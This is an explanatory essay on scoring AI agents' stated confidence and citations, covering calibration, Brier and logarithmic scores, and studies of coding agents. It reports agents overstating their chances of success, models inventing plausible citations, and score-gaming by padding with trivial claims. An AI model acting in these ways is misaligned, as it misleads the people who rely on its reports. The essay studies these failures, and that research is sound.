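# Can the Confidence and Citations Given by AI Agents Be Trusted, Scored and Disputed?

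## What an AI agent asserts when it gives a confidence and a source

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search or code execution. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, credits the AI company Anthropic with clearly defining agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn, the model writes a request, such as a search query or a command. Ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the model writes its final answer. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by Inside Privacy, names agents as a major focus of development and finds models less reliable on projects with many steps.

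An agent's output consists largely of claims, which are statements that can be true or false. Many agents now indicate a claim's reliability with a citation and a stated confidence, which is the agent's written probability that the claim is right. For example, a programmer may receive a code patch with the note "92% sure this fixes the crash", and a manager may receive a research report with a source for every sentence.

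The recipient can also be another agent. Anthropic built its Research product around a lead agent that delegates to subagents working in parallel, and The Decoder describes separate subagents for search and for citations. A sentence in the finished report can therefore pass through several models before a person reads it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an agent that accepts another agent's confident claim also takes on the claim's uncertainty, often without knowing the source of that uncertainty.

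### A report of three claims

Suppose a county council asks an agent how often the state inspects an old road bridge. The agent returns this (invented) report:

| | Claim | Stated confidence | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge carried 14,200 vehicles a day in 2024. | 95% | County traffic survey, 2024 |
| 2 | Its engineers designed it for 9,000 vehicles a day. | 80% | Design report, 1971 |
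| 3 | The state therefore inspects it every year instead of every second year. | 90% | State inspection schedule |

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) treats a response as a sequence of assertions, each with its own degree of decisiveness. "Barack Obama is an American politician" has no hedge, while "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" does. The percentages in the bridge report serve as hedges, but each row of the table contains more than one assertion. Claim 3 contains five: that the state inspects the bridge every year, that this has a 90% chance of being true, that a state inspection schedule exists, that the schedule supports the claim, and that the yearly inspection follows from the traffic figures in claims 1 and 2. Any of these can be false while the others are true.

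The statement in Claim 1 can be false even if its citation is accurate. The 2024 survey may exist and contain the figure 14,200, but the roadside counter behind that figure may have counted every lorry twice. The 95% confidence may still have been reasonable, since an agent that is right 95 times in 100 is also wrong five times.

A faulty confidence is harder to spot. If claim 2 is true and its source is sound, that one case doesn't show whether 80% was right, because a single outcome can only contradict a confidence of 0% or 100%. The 80% is wrong if, say, only half of all the claims to which the agent gives 80% confidence turn out to be true. This mismatch between confidence and frequency is called miscalibration.

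Claim 2 can be true even if the 1971 design report does not support it. A model that saw the figure of 9,000 in its training text can state it correctly but invent a plausible title and date for a report that nobody wrote. Or the report may exist but deal with steel and foundations and contain no traffic figure. In either case, a council officer cannot use the citation to check the claim. A source supports a claim when its content bears the claim out, which is a separate matter from whether the source exists and whether the claim is true.

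Both facts in claim 3 can be true even if the "therefore" connecting them is wrong. Suppose the state inspects every bridge over fifty years old once a year, whatever its traffic. The traffic is 1.58 times the design figure and the schedule lists the bridge for yearly inspection, but the inspections are yearly because of the bridge's age. If a council built a bypass to reduce inspection costs, the bridge would still be inspected every year.

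When a claim rests on earlier claims, their confidence levels also constrain one another. If errors in claims 1 and 2 are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The agent gives claim 3 a confidence of 90%. Even if yearly inspection were certain whenever both earlier claims are true, the remaining 0.14 would have to come from the 24% of cases in which at least one is false. The agent would need to put the chance of yearly inspection in those cases at 0.14 / 0.24 or more, which is at least about 58%. That is reasonable for an agent that has read the schedule, but hard to defend for one that has only the two traffic figures. A reader can't tell from the 90% alone which evidence the agent had.

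Independence is itself an assumption, and Lin, Lan and colleagues show with a coin how badly it can mislead. Let two steps each succeed half the time. If both succeed on heads, the pair succeeds half the time; if one needs heads and the other tails, the pair never succeeds. Multiplying gives a quarter in both cases. (For the bridge the damage is small: whatever the dependence, the chance that claims 1 and 2 are both true lies between 75% and 80%.)

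### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. *ConfTuner* (2025), a paper on training models to state their confidence, applies this to a line such as "Confidence: 80%". After the fixed words "Confidence: ", the model has a probability for each number from 0 to 100, and it prints one of them. If it assigns 50% to "90", 30% to "95" and 20% to "80", it will most likely print 90. The 50% is the probability of printing "90", not the probability that the bridge figure is right.

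Researchers can also compute a confidence from the model's internal states. A common recipe, which *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses, averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer:

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.60 and 0.99 gets an internal confidence of 0.83. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, observed that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. When a fact can be phrased in many ways, a model can be certain of the fact and still give each phrasing a low probability. Many deployed systems also do not expose token probabilities, so their users see only the stated confidence.

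Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token-probability confidence in 30 openly available models. The correlation across eight classification tasks was 0.48 when they averaged over whole tasks, models and prompts. For single answers, the level at which a reader decides what to check, it averaged 0.135, which is close to no relation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above the token-probability figure on the same questions. Its questions were very hard for its models (Gemma-3-4B answered under 16% correctly), so other agents may not show gaps that large.

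One reason for the divergence is that a model learns expressions of doubt the way it learns any other phrase. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models that had not been trained on human feedback. A model trained on classical Chinese texts hedged in 8.3% of its answers to questions within the range of its training text and in 3.5% of its answers to questions outside it, although a reader would want more hedging outside that range. The paper attributes this to the rhetorical habits of the texts.

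The stated number seems to draw on an evaluation of the answer that takes place before the model reaches the point of giving a rating. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B, a model from their employer, Google DeepMind. Six measures built from token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence, while its internal activity at the token just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers copied that activity from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

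The confidence a model states apparently leaves out much of the information it holds about its own accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal of accuracy that was almost at right angles to the signal that governs the stated number. Forcing the stated number's signal to follow the accuracy signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

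The confidence an agent states, such as "92% sure" on a patch, also depends partly on how the request for it is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. A right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 95% of the time, though this figure is imprecise because each model made fewer than ten errors. The researchers then kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, in one case by asking for the probability of being wrong. The rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

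### Training by feedback, and models as judges

After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two outputs they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, a program instead compares the final answer with a key, or runs the code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Developers can also reward single steps, but then they need a label for every step or an estimate made by letting the agent continue many times from the same point.

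For the bridge report, a rater with ten minutes and no copy of the 1971 document may well prefer a precise figure with a source to "I could not find the design traffic". A program that checks claim 3 against the stored answer "every year" gives it full reward whatever reason the agent offered. Neither scheme rewards an honest confidence of 80% unless its designers add a term for that.

Some evidence suggests that tuning of this general kind makes a model's confidence match its accuracy less well. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 0.29 in models tuned to follow instructions, compared with 0.19 in the corresponding untuned models. The effect on token probabilities may be easier to undo. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that their RLHF models looked miscalibrated on several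 tests, but they corrected most of the miscalibration by dividing all the token scores by one constant.

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers often give the job to another language model. This model, called a judge, receives a claim, a source text or answer key, and instructions, and it returns a verdict such as "supported" or "contradicted". A program that decides whether a source supports a claim is called a verifier. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims, each with a confidence, about each of 20 people, and had Claude Sonnet 5 compare the claims with Wikipedia. The judge marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted. The researchers read all 20 and overturned 15, which cut the count of contradicted claims to 5. They checked only the "contradicted" verdicts, so any false claim that the judge had wrongly marked as supported would still be counted as supported.

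### The papers of 2022

Research on models that state their confidence in words goes back mainly to Lin, Hilton and Evans. They trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example contained a problem, GPT-3's answer and a confidence equal to the share of problems of that type that GPT-3 got right. The method is crude, as they acknowledged. It can assign a low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" just because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

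They then tested GPT-3 on unfamiliar problems and measured the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where 0 is perfect and a constant confidence of 50% scores 25. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the stated confidence scored 22.0 and the token probabilities 37.4. On multiplication and division, the token probabilities did better, scoring 10.4 against 15.5 for the stated confidence. Giving the same confidence for every question there scored 15.3, about as good as the stated confidence. GPT-3 had learned to state a useful confidence, but the skill carried over only partly to unfamiliar problems.

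Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, showed a model a question with an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true, and read off the probability of the token "True". This probability, P(True), concerns the claim and avoids the trouble with paraphrases. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. P(IK) was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, but it rose when the researchers supplied a text relevant to the question, which was an early link between a model's confidence and its sources. Work on citation had begun slightly earlier, and Kadavath and colleagues credit Nakano and colleagues (2021) and Menick and colleagues (2022) with bringing web search and citation into language models.

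The 2022 experiments on confidence used short questions with an answer key. The council has no answer key for its bridge, only a number and a source beside each claim. One question is whether anyone can score those numbers and sources. That takes enough claims whose truth is known, and a score that an agent cannot improve by misstating what it believes. Another is whether the council can dispute claim 2 and get a ruling from a person or program able to find out what the 1971 report contains. A third open question is whether enough training on the judgments of raters, who reward what convinces them, produces claims and long arguments that persuade people without being reliable. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) defines reliability as a model's capacity to do its job accurately, consistently and robustly.

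## When a stated confidence is informative enough to score

The county council could score its agent if it kept a record of settled claims, which are claims someone has checked well enough to count as true or false. If the record held 100 claims, all about old bridges, and 35 were true, the agent's base rate (the share of its claims that are true) would be 35%. The agent gives each claim a confidence c from 0 to 1, and the outcome y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

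A stated confidence is informative enough to score only if it adds something to the base rate, which the council can work out for itself. It should predict outcomes better than giving the base rate of 35% for every claim, and it should improve some decision the council has to make. There must also be enough settled claims to show that the improvement isn't luck.

### Calibration and discrimination

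An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches the frequency of true claims at every level it uses, so that 80% of its claims at 80% are true. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A scorer sorts the N claims into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group k by its number of claims nₖ:

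ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |share true in group k − mean confidence in group k|

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the scorer groups claims by stated confidence. Suppose an agent states 85% confidence in one set of claims and is right on 95% of them, then states 95% confidence in an equally large set and is right on 85%. If one group covers 80% to 100%, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is 0. If the scorer splits that group at 90%, each new group is off by 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.10. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of groups can change which of two methods ranks first.

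Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, whatever its general level. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the usual measure, AUROC, as a bet. Draw one true claim and one false claim at random, and bet that the true one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets that you would win, with ties counting as half a win:

AUROC = P(c_true > c_false) + ½ P(c_true = c_false)

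An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means every true claim has a higher confidence than every false one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so an agent that halved all of them would keep the same AUROC.

An agent that always states its average accuracy as its confidence gets a perfect ECE but gives no hint of which claims are wrong. If it says 35% on all 100 bridge claims, its ECE is 0 because 35% of them are true, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every true claim is tied with every false one. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, gives this problem as a reason to report other measures alongside ECE.

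### The Brier score

The Brier score responds to both properties. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for weather forecasters, who had argued for more than half a century about how to judge a forecast. For true-or-false claims, the score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

An agent can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating what it believes, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent believes that a claim is true with probability p, and it reports q. If the claim is true the penalty is (1 − q)², and if it is false the penalty is q². The expected score is

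p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the confidence the agent reports. The term (q − p)² is 0 when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the agent reports what it believes. An agent that is 80% confident expects a score of 0.16 if it reports 80% and 0.1825 if it reports 95%.

Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule merely proper if no report beats the honest one but another may tie with it. Some scores that look just as reasonable are not strictly proper. The plain gap |c − y|, without the square, rewards exaggeration, because an agent that believes 80% expects a penalty of 0.32 if it says 80% but only 0.20 if it says 100%. ECE is not strictly proper either, a criticism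 that *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) records. An agent that believes 60% about half its claims and 10% about the rest can say 35% about all of them and still expect to look calibrated.

The logarithmic score is the main alternative. Its penalty is −ln q for a true claim and −ln(1 − q) for a false one. The expected penalty, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is lowest at q = p, so this score is also strictly proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident errors. The penalty for a false claim at 99% is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 100%, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite. A single false claim at 100% would make an agent's average logarithmic penalty permanently infinite, so a scorer who uses this score has to cap the confidences first. The Brier score needs no cap, but it barely distinguishes a false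 claim at 99% from one at 99.99%.

### Splitting the score into parts

The algebra of the proof also shows what makes up a Brier score. Take all the claims at one stated confidence qₖ, and let oₖ be the share of them that are true. Their mean squared gap is (qₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) writes the whole score as the weighted average of these two pieces. The second piece, averaged over the groups, equals the variance at the base rate, o(1 − o), minus the spread of the groups around the base rate o. That gives three terms:

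Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Brier = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate variance

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, credits this split to Murphy (1973) and calls the terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty, as meteorologists do. The name "reliability" can be confusing because a high value is bad.

For the council's agent, the base-rate variance is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Here are four reports it might have given on the same 100 claims. In the last two, it divides the claims into the same two halves, where 60% of the claims in the first half and 10% in the second are true.

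| Report | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 35% | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always 73% | 0.1444 | 0 | 0.372 | 0.961 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 60% on one half, 10% on the other | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.165 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.775 |
| 95% on one half, 70% on the other | 0.2413 | 0.0625 | 0.406 | 1.174 | 0.475 | 0.775 |

Always reporting the 35% base rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, and its score equals the base-rate variance. Always reporting 73% is just as uninformative, and being too high adds (0.73 − 0.35)² = 0.1444 to the score. Only the 60/10 report beats the base rate. Each half lies 25 points from the base rate, which lowers the score by 0.25² = 0.0625.

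The logarithmic score puts the four reports in the same order here. It also splits in a similar way, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the squared gap, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021).

Siegert calls a forecast useful if it scores better than the base-rate variance, or equivalently if its discrimination exceeds its calibration error. His example shows how easily an otherwise accurate forecaster can fail this test. An event's probability is 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally often. The forecaster states the exact probability in the first five cases but says 100% when the probability is 55%. The base rate is 30%, which gives a variance of 0.21. The forecaster's discrimination is 0.029 and its calibration error is 0.034, so it scores slightly worse than someone who always says 30%.

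### Reports that rescaling can repair

Someone who knows the record of Siegert's forecaster can easily correct it by reading every "100%" as "55%", which lowers its score to 0.181. The 95/70 report in the last row of the table can be corrected the same way. It has the worst Brier score of the four, but if the council reads 95% as 60% and 70% as 10%, it recovers the 60/10 report and its score of 0.165. The council can't recover such a report from "always 73%", because it can only replace 73% with another single number, and the best choice is 35%.

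Relabeling can therefore repair a miscalibrated report but not an uninformative one. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on improving forecasts from their track record, shows that relabeling achieves the lowest possible score when it replaces each stated confidence with how often claims given that confidence were correct. If that score is below the base-rate variance, the report is repairable. If the two are equal, the stated confidences contain no information to recover.

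Simple repairs aren't always enough. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the log odds of every confidence by the same constant. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that this preserves the ranking of the claims. But it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, such as from 70% to 10%, so the 95/70 report would get no lower than 0.25. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits the relabeling that best matches the record without reversing the order of any two confidences, and here it would find the right one.

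Correcting an agent's stated confidence requires a record of settled claims, and the new claims must resemble the old ones. Meyer and colleagues showed that rewording the request shifts an agent's numbers, so a relabeling learned under one wording may not work under another. A reader who sees "95%" beside a claim and has no such record can't correct the number, so for that reader the 95/70 agent is a bad one.

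### Decisions that the number improves

The council has to decide which claims to rely on. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice with a threshold t. Relying on a true claim gains 1 point, relying on a false one loses t/(1 − t), and setting a claim aside gains nothing. If a claim has probability p of being true, the expected gain from relying on it is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. Relying on a false claim loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 4 points at 80%.

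At a threshold of 50%, the 60/10 report leads the council to rely on the 50 claims rated 60%, of which 30 are true and 20 false, for a gain of 10 points. With "always 35%" it relies on nothing and gains nothing, and with "always 73%" it relies on everything and loses 30 points. If the threshold rises to 80%, the 60/10 report gives the council nothing to rely on and is no better than "always 35%". The 60/10 report improves decisions only for thresholds between 10% and 60%, so a report can beat the base rate and still be no use to an engineer who won't act on anything below 95%.

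Wu and colleagues average the gain over all thresholds to get their own score. A claim stated with confidence c scores c if it is true and c + ln(1 − c) if it is false. Under this score too, an agent gets its best expected result by stating what it believes. The logarithmic score penalizes 1% confidence in a true claim as much as 99% confidence in a false one. Wu and colleagues' score gives 0.01 for the first and −3.6 for the second, because a true claim that nobody relies on does no damage.

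An agent can also state an informative confidence and then not act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found models that failed to abstain even though the calibration of their stated confidence remained stable.

### How many settled claims it takes

Suppose an agent says 80% but in the long run is right 70% of the time. The standard error of a share p among n independent claims is √(p(1 − p)/n). After 25 claims it is √(0.7 × 0.3/25) = 0.092, so the gap of 0.10 is about 1.1 standard errors, which often occurs by chance. After 100 claims the standard error is 0.046 and the gap is 2.2 standard errors, just above the two that researchers usually require. If the agent is right 75% of the time, the gap is half as large and takes about 300 claims to reach two standard errors. An agent that uses ten confidence levels needs these numbers of claims at each level.

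Small samples also make well-calibrated agents look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated agent makes 25 claims at 80% confidence, the share that are true will differ from 80% by about 6 points on average, and ECE counts that difference as error. Siegert notes that the standard estimates of the Brier components are biased, and that the known correction removes only part of the bias.

The less informative a report is, the more claims it takes to show that it beats the base rate. For the 60/10 report, the advantage over always saying 35% reaches two standard errors after about 42 claims. An agent that correctly gave 40% on half the claims and 30% on the other half would need about 1,440. So a council with 100 settled claims can recognize a very informative agent, but it can't tell a slightly informative agent from an uninformative one.

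### Which claims go into the score

An agent can get a good score by making only easy claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and the agent states 95% confidence every time, its expected Brier score is 0.0475, far better than the 0.165 of the 60/10 report, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish its true claims from its false ones. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases. Meteorologists try to correct for difficulty with a skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 − Brier/(base-rate variance). This skill score is 0 for the agent that makes easy claims and 0.27 for the 60/10 agent. Skill scores are generally not proper, but Murphy showed that with the Brier skill score, the gain from misstating confidence becomes negligible when there are many independent forecasts.

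Padding with trivial claims also inflates the skill score. Suppose an agent says 35% on all 100 bridge claims, then adds 100 trivial truths, such as that the bridge crosses a river, at 100%. Its Brier score falls to 0.114, its skill rises to 0.48 and its AUROC rises to 0.87, but its confidence still doesn't distinguish one bridge claim from another. The council can guard against this by setting the questions in advance, scoring trivial and hard ones separately, and counting the questions an agent declined to answer.

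Some claims are partly true. The 1971 bridge may have a design figure of 9,000 vehicles a day, but only on weekdays. The council could split the claim in two and ask for a confidence on each part, or agree beforehand how accurate a claim must be to count as true. It could also record the outcome as y = 0.5. The agent would then minimize its expected Brier score by reporting the expected value of y, which is no longer simply the probability that the claim is true. An agent could report 50% because it is certain the claim is half true, or because it thinks the claim is equally likely to be wholly true or wholly false.

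Other claims never get settled. In the biography test by Meyer and colleagues, the evidence supported 83 of the 100 claims and was insufficient to settle 12. Of the 88 settled claims, 94% were true, but the share of all 100 that were true could be anywhere from 83% to 95%. Wrong labels also distort the score, because a true claim marked as false looks the same as overconfidence. On their trivia questions, one answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so the correct answer, eight, counted as an error. After the researchers fixed such cases and dropped one disputed question, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 5.

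Claims that depend on one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims. If 20 claims rest on the same traffic survey and its counter was faulty, they may all be wrong. The agent should still state its honest probability for each, since the proof above applies to each claim separately, but the standard errors grow. With 100 claims in clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, the record provides about as much evidence as 100/(1 + 19 × 0.2) = 21 independent claims, and the gap of 2.2 standard errors shrinks to 1.0. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* accounts for this dependence by resampling whole questions at random, each with all its answers, and measuring how much the result varies between samples.

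### The next step, this attempt or the whole task

When an agent works through many steps, "90% sure" can refer to different outcomes. Suppose a coding agent needs ten steps to produce a patch, each with a 95% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the agent may try three times and the attempts are independent, the task succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a misreading of the bug report, retrying doesn't help and the probability stays at about 60%. With independent attempts, the agent could honestly report 95% for the next step, 60% for the attempt or 94% for the task. A scorer who compares the 95% with the outcomes of whole attempts would wrongly find the agent overconfident by 35 points.

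The timing of a stated confidence also matters because, as *CALIBER* notes, its position in the output determines what information it can draw on. The agent has only the question before its first search, but by the last step it has read the sources and made its mistakes. Lin and colleagues therefore ask for calibration at each step separately. They had an agent answer 300 questions and state, at every step, the probability that its final answer would be right. It was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 at the sixth, which only 15 attempts reached. A single isotonic relabeling for all steps cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the errors at late steps almost unchanged.

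The 300 attempts gave 954 stated confidences. Because confidences from the same attempt share one outcome, Lin and colleagues resample whole attempts. They also replace the constant base rate with a tougher comparison, a formula that uses only the number of steps taken so far. Otherwise, an agent that grows less confident as it runs may look informative only because longer attempts fail more often.

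## How well agents' stated confidence matches their results

An agent's confidence is easy to compare with its results on coding tasks, because tests show whether each patch works. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across about four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27%.

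For each attempt, a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. This copy could read the files, search the code and inspect its history, but it couldn't run anything. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. The researchers also repeated the final review with a prompt that told the copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

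### Estimates before and after the work

| Model and share of tasks solved | When it gave the estimate | Mean estimate | AUROC | Brier | Brier if it always stated the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
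| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Every Brier score in the table is worse than the score for always stating the base rate. GPT's reviews of finished patches are close to the "always 73%" report on the bridge, which scored 0.37. GPT scored 0.40, so varying its confidence from task to task made its score worse overall. Gemini and Claude also did worse than a constant would have. Gemini scored 0.65 when a constant 77% would have scored 0.47, and Claude scored 0.36 when a constant 61% would have scored 0.31.

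The errors were mostly overestimates of the chance of success. Across all models and prompts, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

A record of past results could correct the general level of these numbers, but it would recover little information about single patches. With only 100 tasks per model, the AUROC values are also imprecise. For reviews of finished patches, the 95% intervals are 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, and both include 0.5.

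All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though the models had less information beforehand. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The initial estimate was a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting inside Chromium, the software the browser runs on. After reading a plausible patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent patch draws the reviewer's attention away from the difficulty of the task. That may be right, but none of the three differences is statistically significant, and all three would lean the same way by chance at least one time in four.

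A second opinion from another model was not a reliable safeguard. Before the work, the three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Models' preference for their own work can't explain the overconfidence in general. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT was more confident in its own patches (74%) than in Gemini's (51%), but Gemini was also more confident in GPT's patches (91%) than in its own (72%).

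### Doubt in the middle of an attempt

Someone who pays for an agent's time would like to stop a failing attempt early, so it matters whether the agent's confidence changes as it works. Between the first and last of the three checks, mean confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Claude's actual success rate was 27%, so it ended up underconfident.

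The fall in confidence was about as large in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so it gave little help in choosing which attempts to stop. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both checks. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). It fell in 97% of attempts, so a manager who stopped every attempt in which Claude lost confidence would have stopped nearly all of them.

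Gemini is a possible exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the second and third. However, Gemini solved only 22 tasks, and the uncertainty interval around 0.64, calculated with a standard formula, runs from about 0.50 to 0.78.

Confidence also recovered when the reviewer saw a finished patch. Claude's mean estimate rose from 17% when three quarters of the steps were done to 61% at the end, and GPT's rose from 47% to 73%.

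### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates and brought them closer to the results. In a task on Open Library, an online book catalog, the agent had added one line so that a search would fetch a missing identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the identifier again, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. The bug-focused review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

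An agent's calibration can improve because it judges its work better or merely because it gives lower estimates. If an agent succeeds a third of the time but puts its chance of success at 73%, subtracting 12 points from every estimate improves its calibration even if it is no better at telling which patches work. Kaddour and colleagues found that the prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 points for patches that failed, so it didn't help GPT tell them apart.

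Rescaling is a better way to make this kind of correction. The researchers used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated confidence into a chance of success. It lowered the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt lowered it only to 0.30. But always stating the base rate would achieve an equally low ECE, and with an AUROC of 0.58, GPT's rescaled numbers can't be much more informative than that.

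The prompt may have lowered the other two models' estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but neither difference is statistically significant.

### What the coding result depends on

An agent's measured overconfidence depends on how difficult the tasks are. An agent that always says 75% looks badly overconfident on tasks it solves a third of the time, but perfectly calibrated on tasks it solves three quarters of the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since this experiment. If those models solve more of the tasks, the gap between stated confidence and success rate will shrink even if their confidence is no more informative, so AUROC would be the better measure in a repeat of the test.

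The AUROC also depends on the kind of work. It was about 0.95 in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. A trivia question needs one fact, while a patch can fail because of code the reviewer never opened.

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents' stated confidence was useful over longer runs of up to 50 steps, using four models in three experiments. Stated confidence did not consistently beat a formula based on the number of steps taken, and averaging over all steps hid the agents' overconfidence at late steps.

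### Small models that are nearly always sure

Small models can be extremely overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model reported near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, of which 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 means it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

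The model's internal state contained better information about whether an answer was right, but a user who sees only the words "95% sure" gets almost none of it. A measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible first words of the answer had an AUROC of 0.70. Cacioli also trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. Their AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and word position they read.

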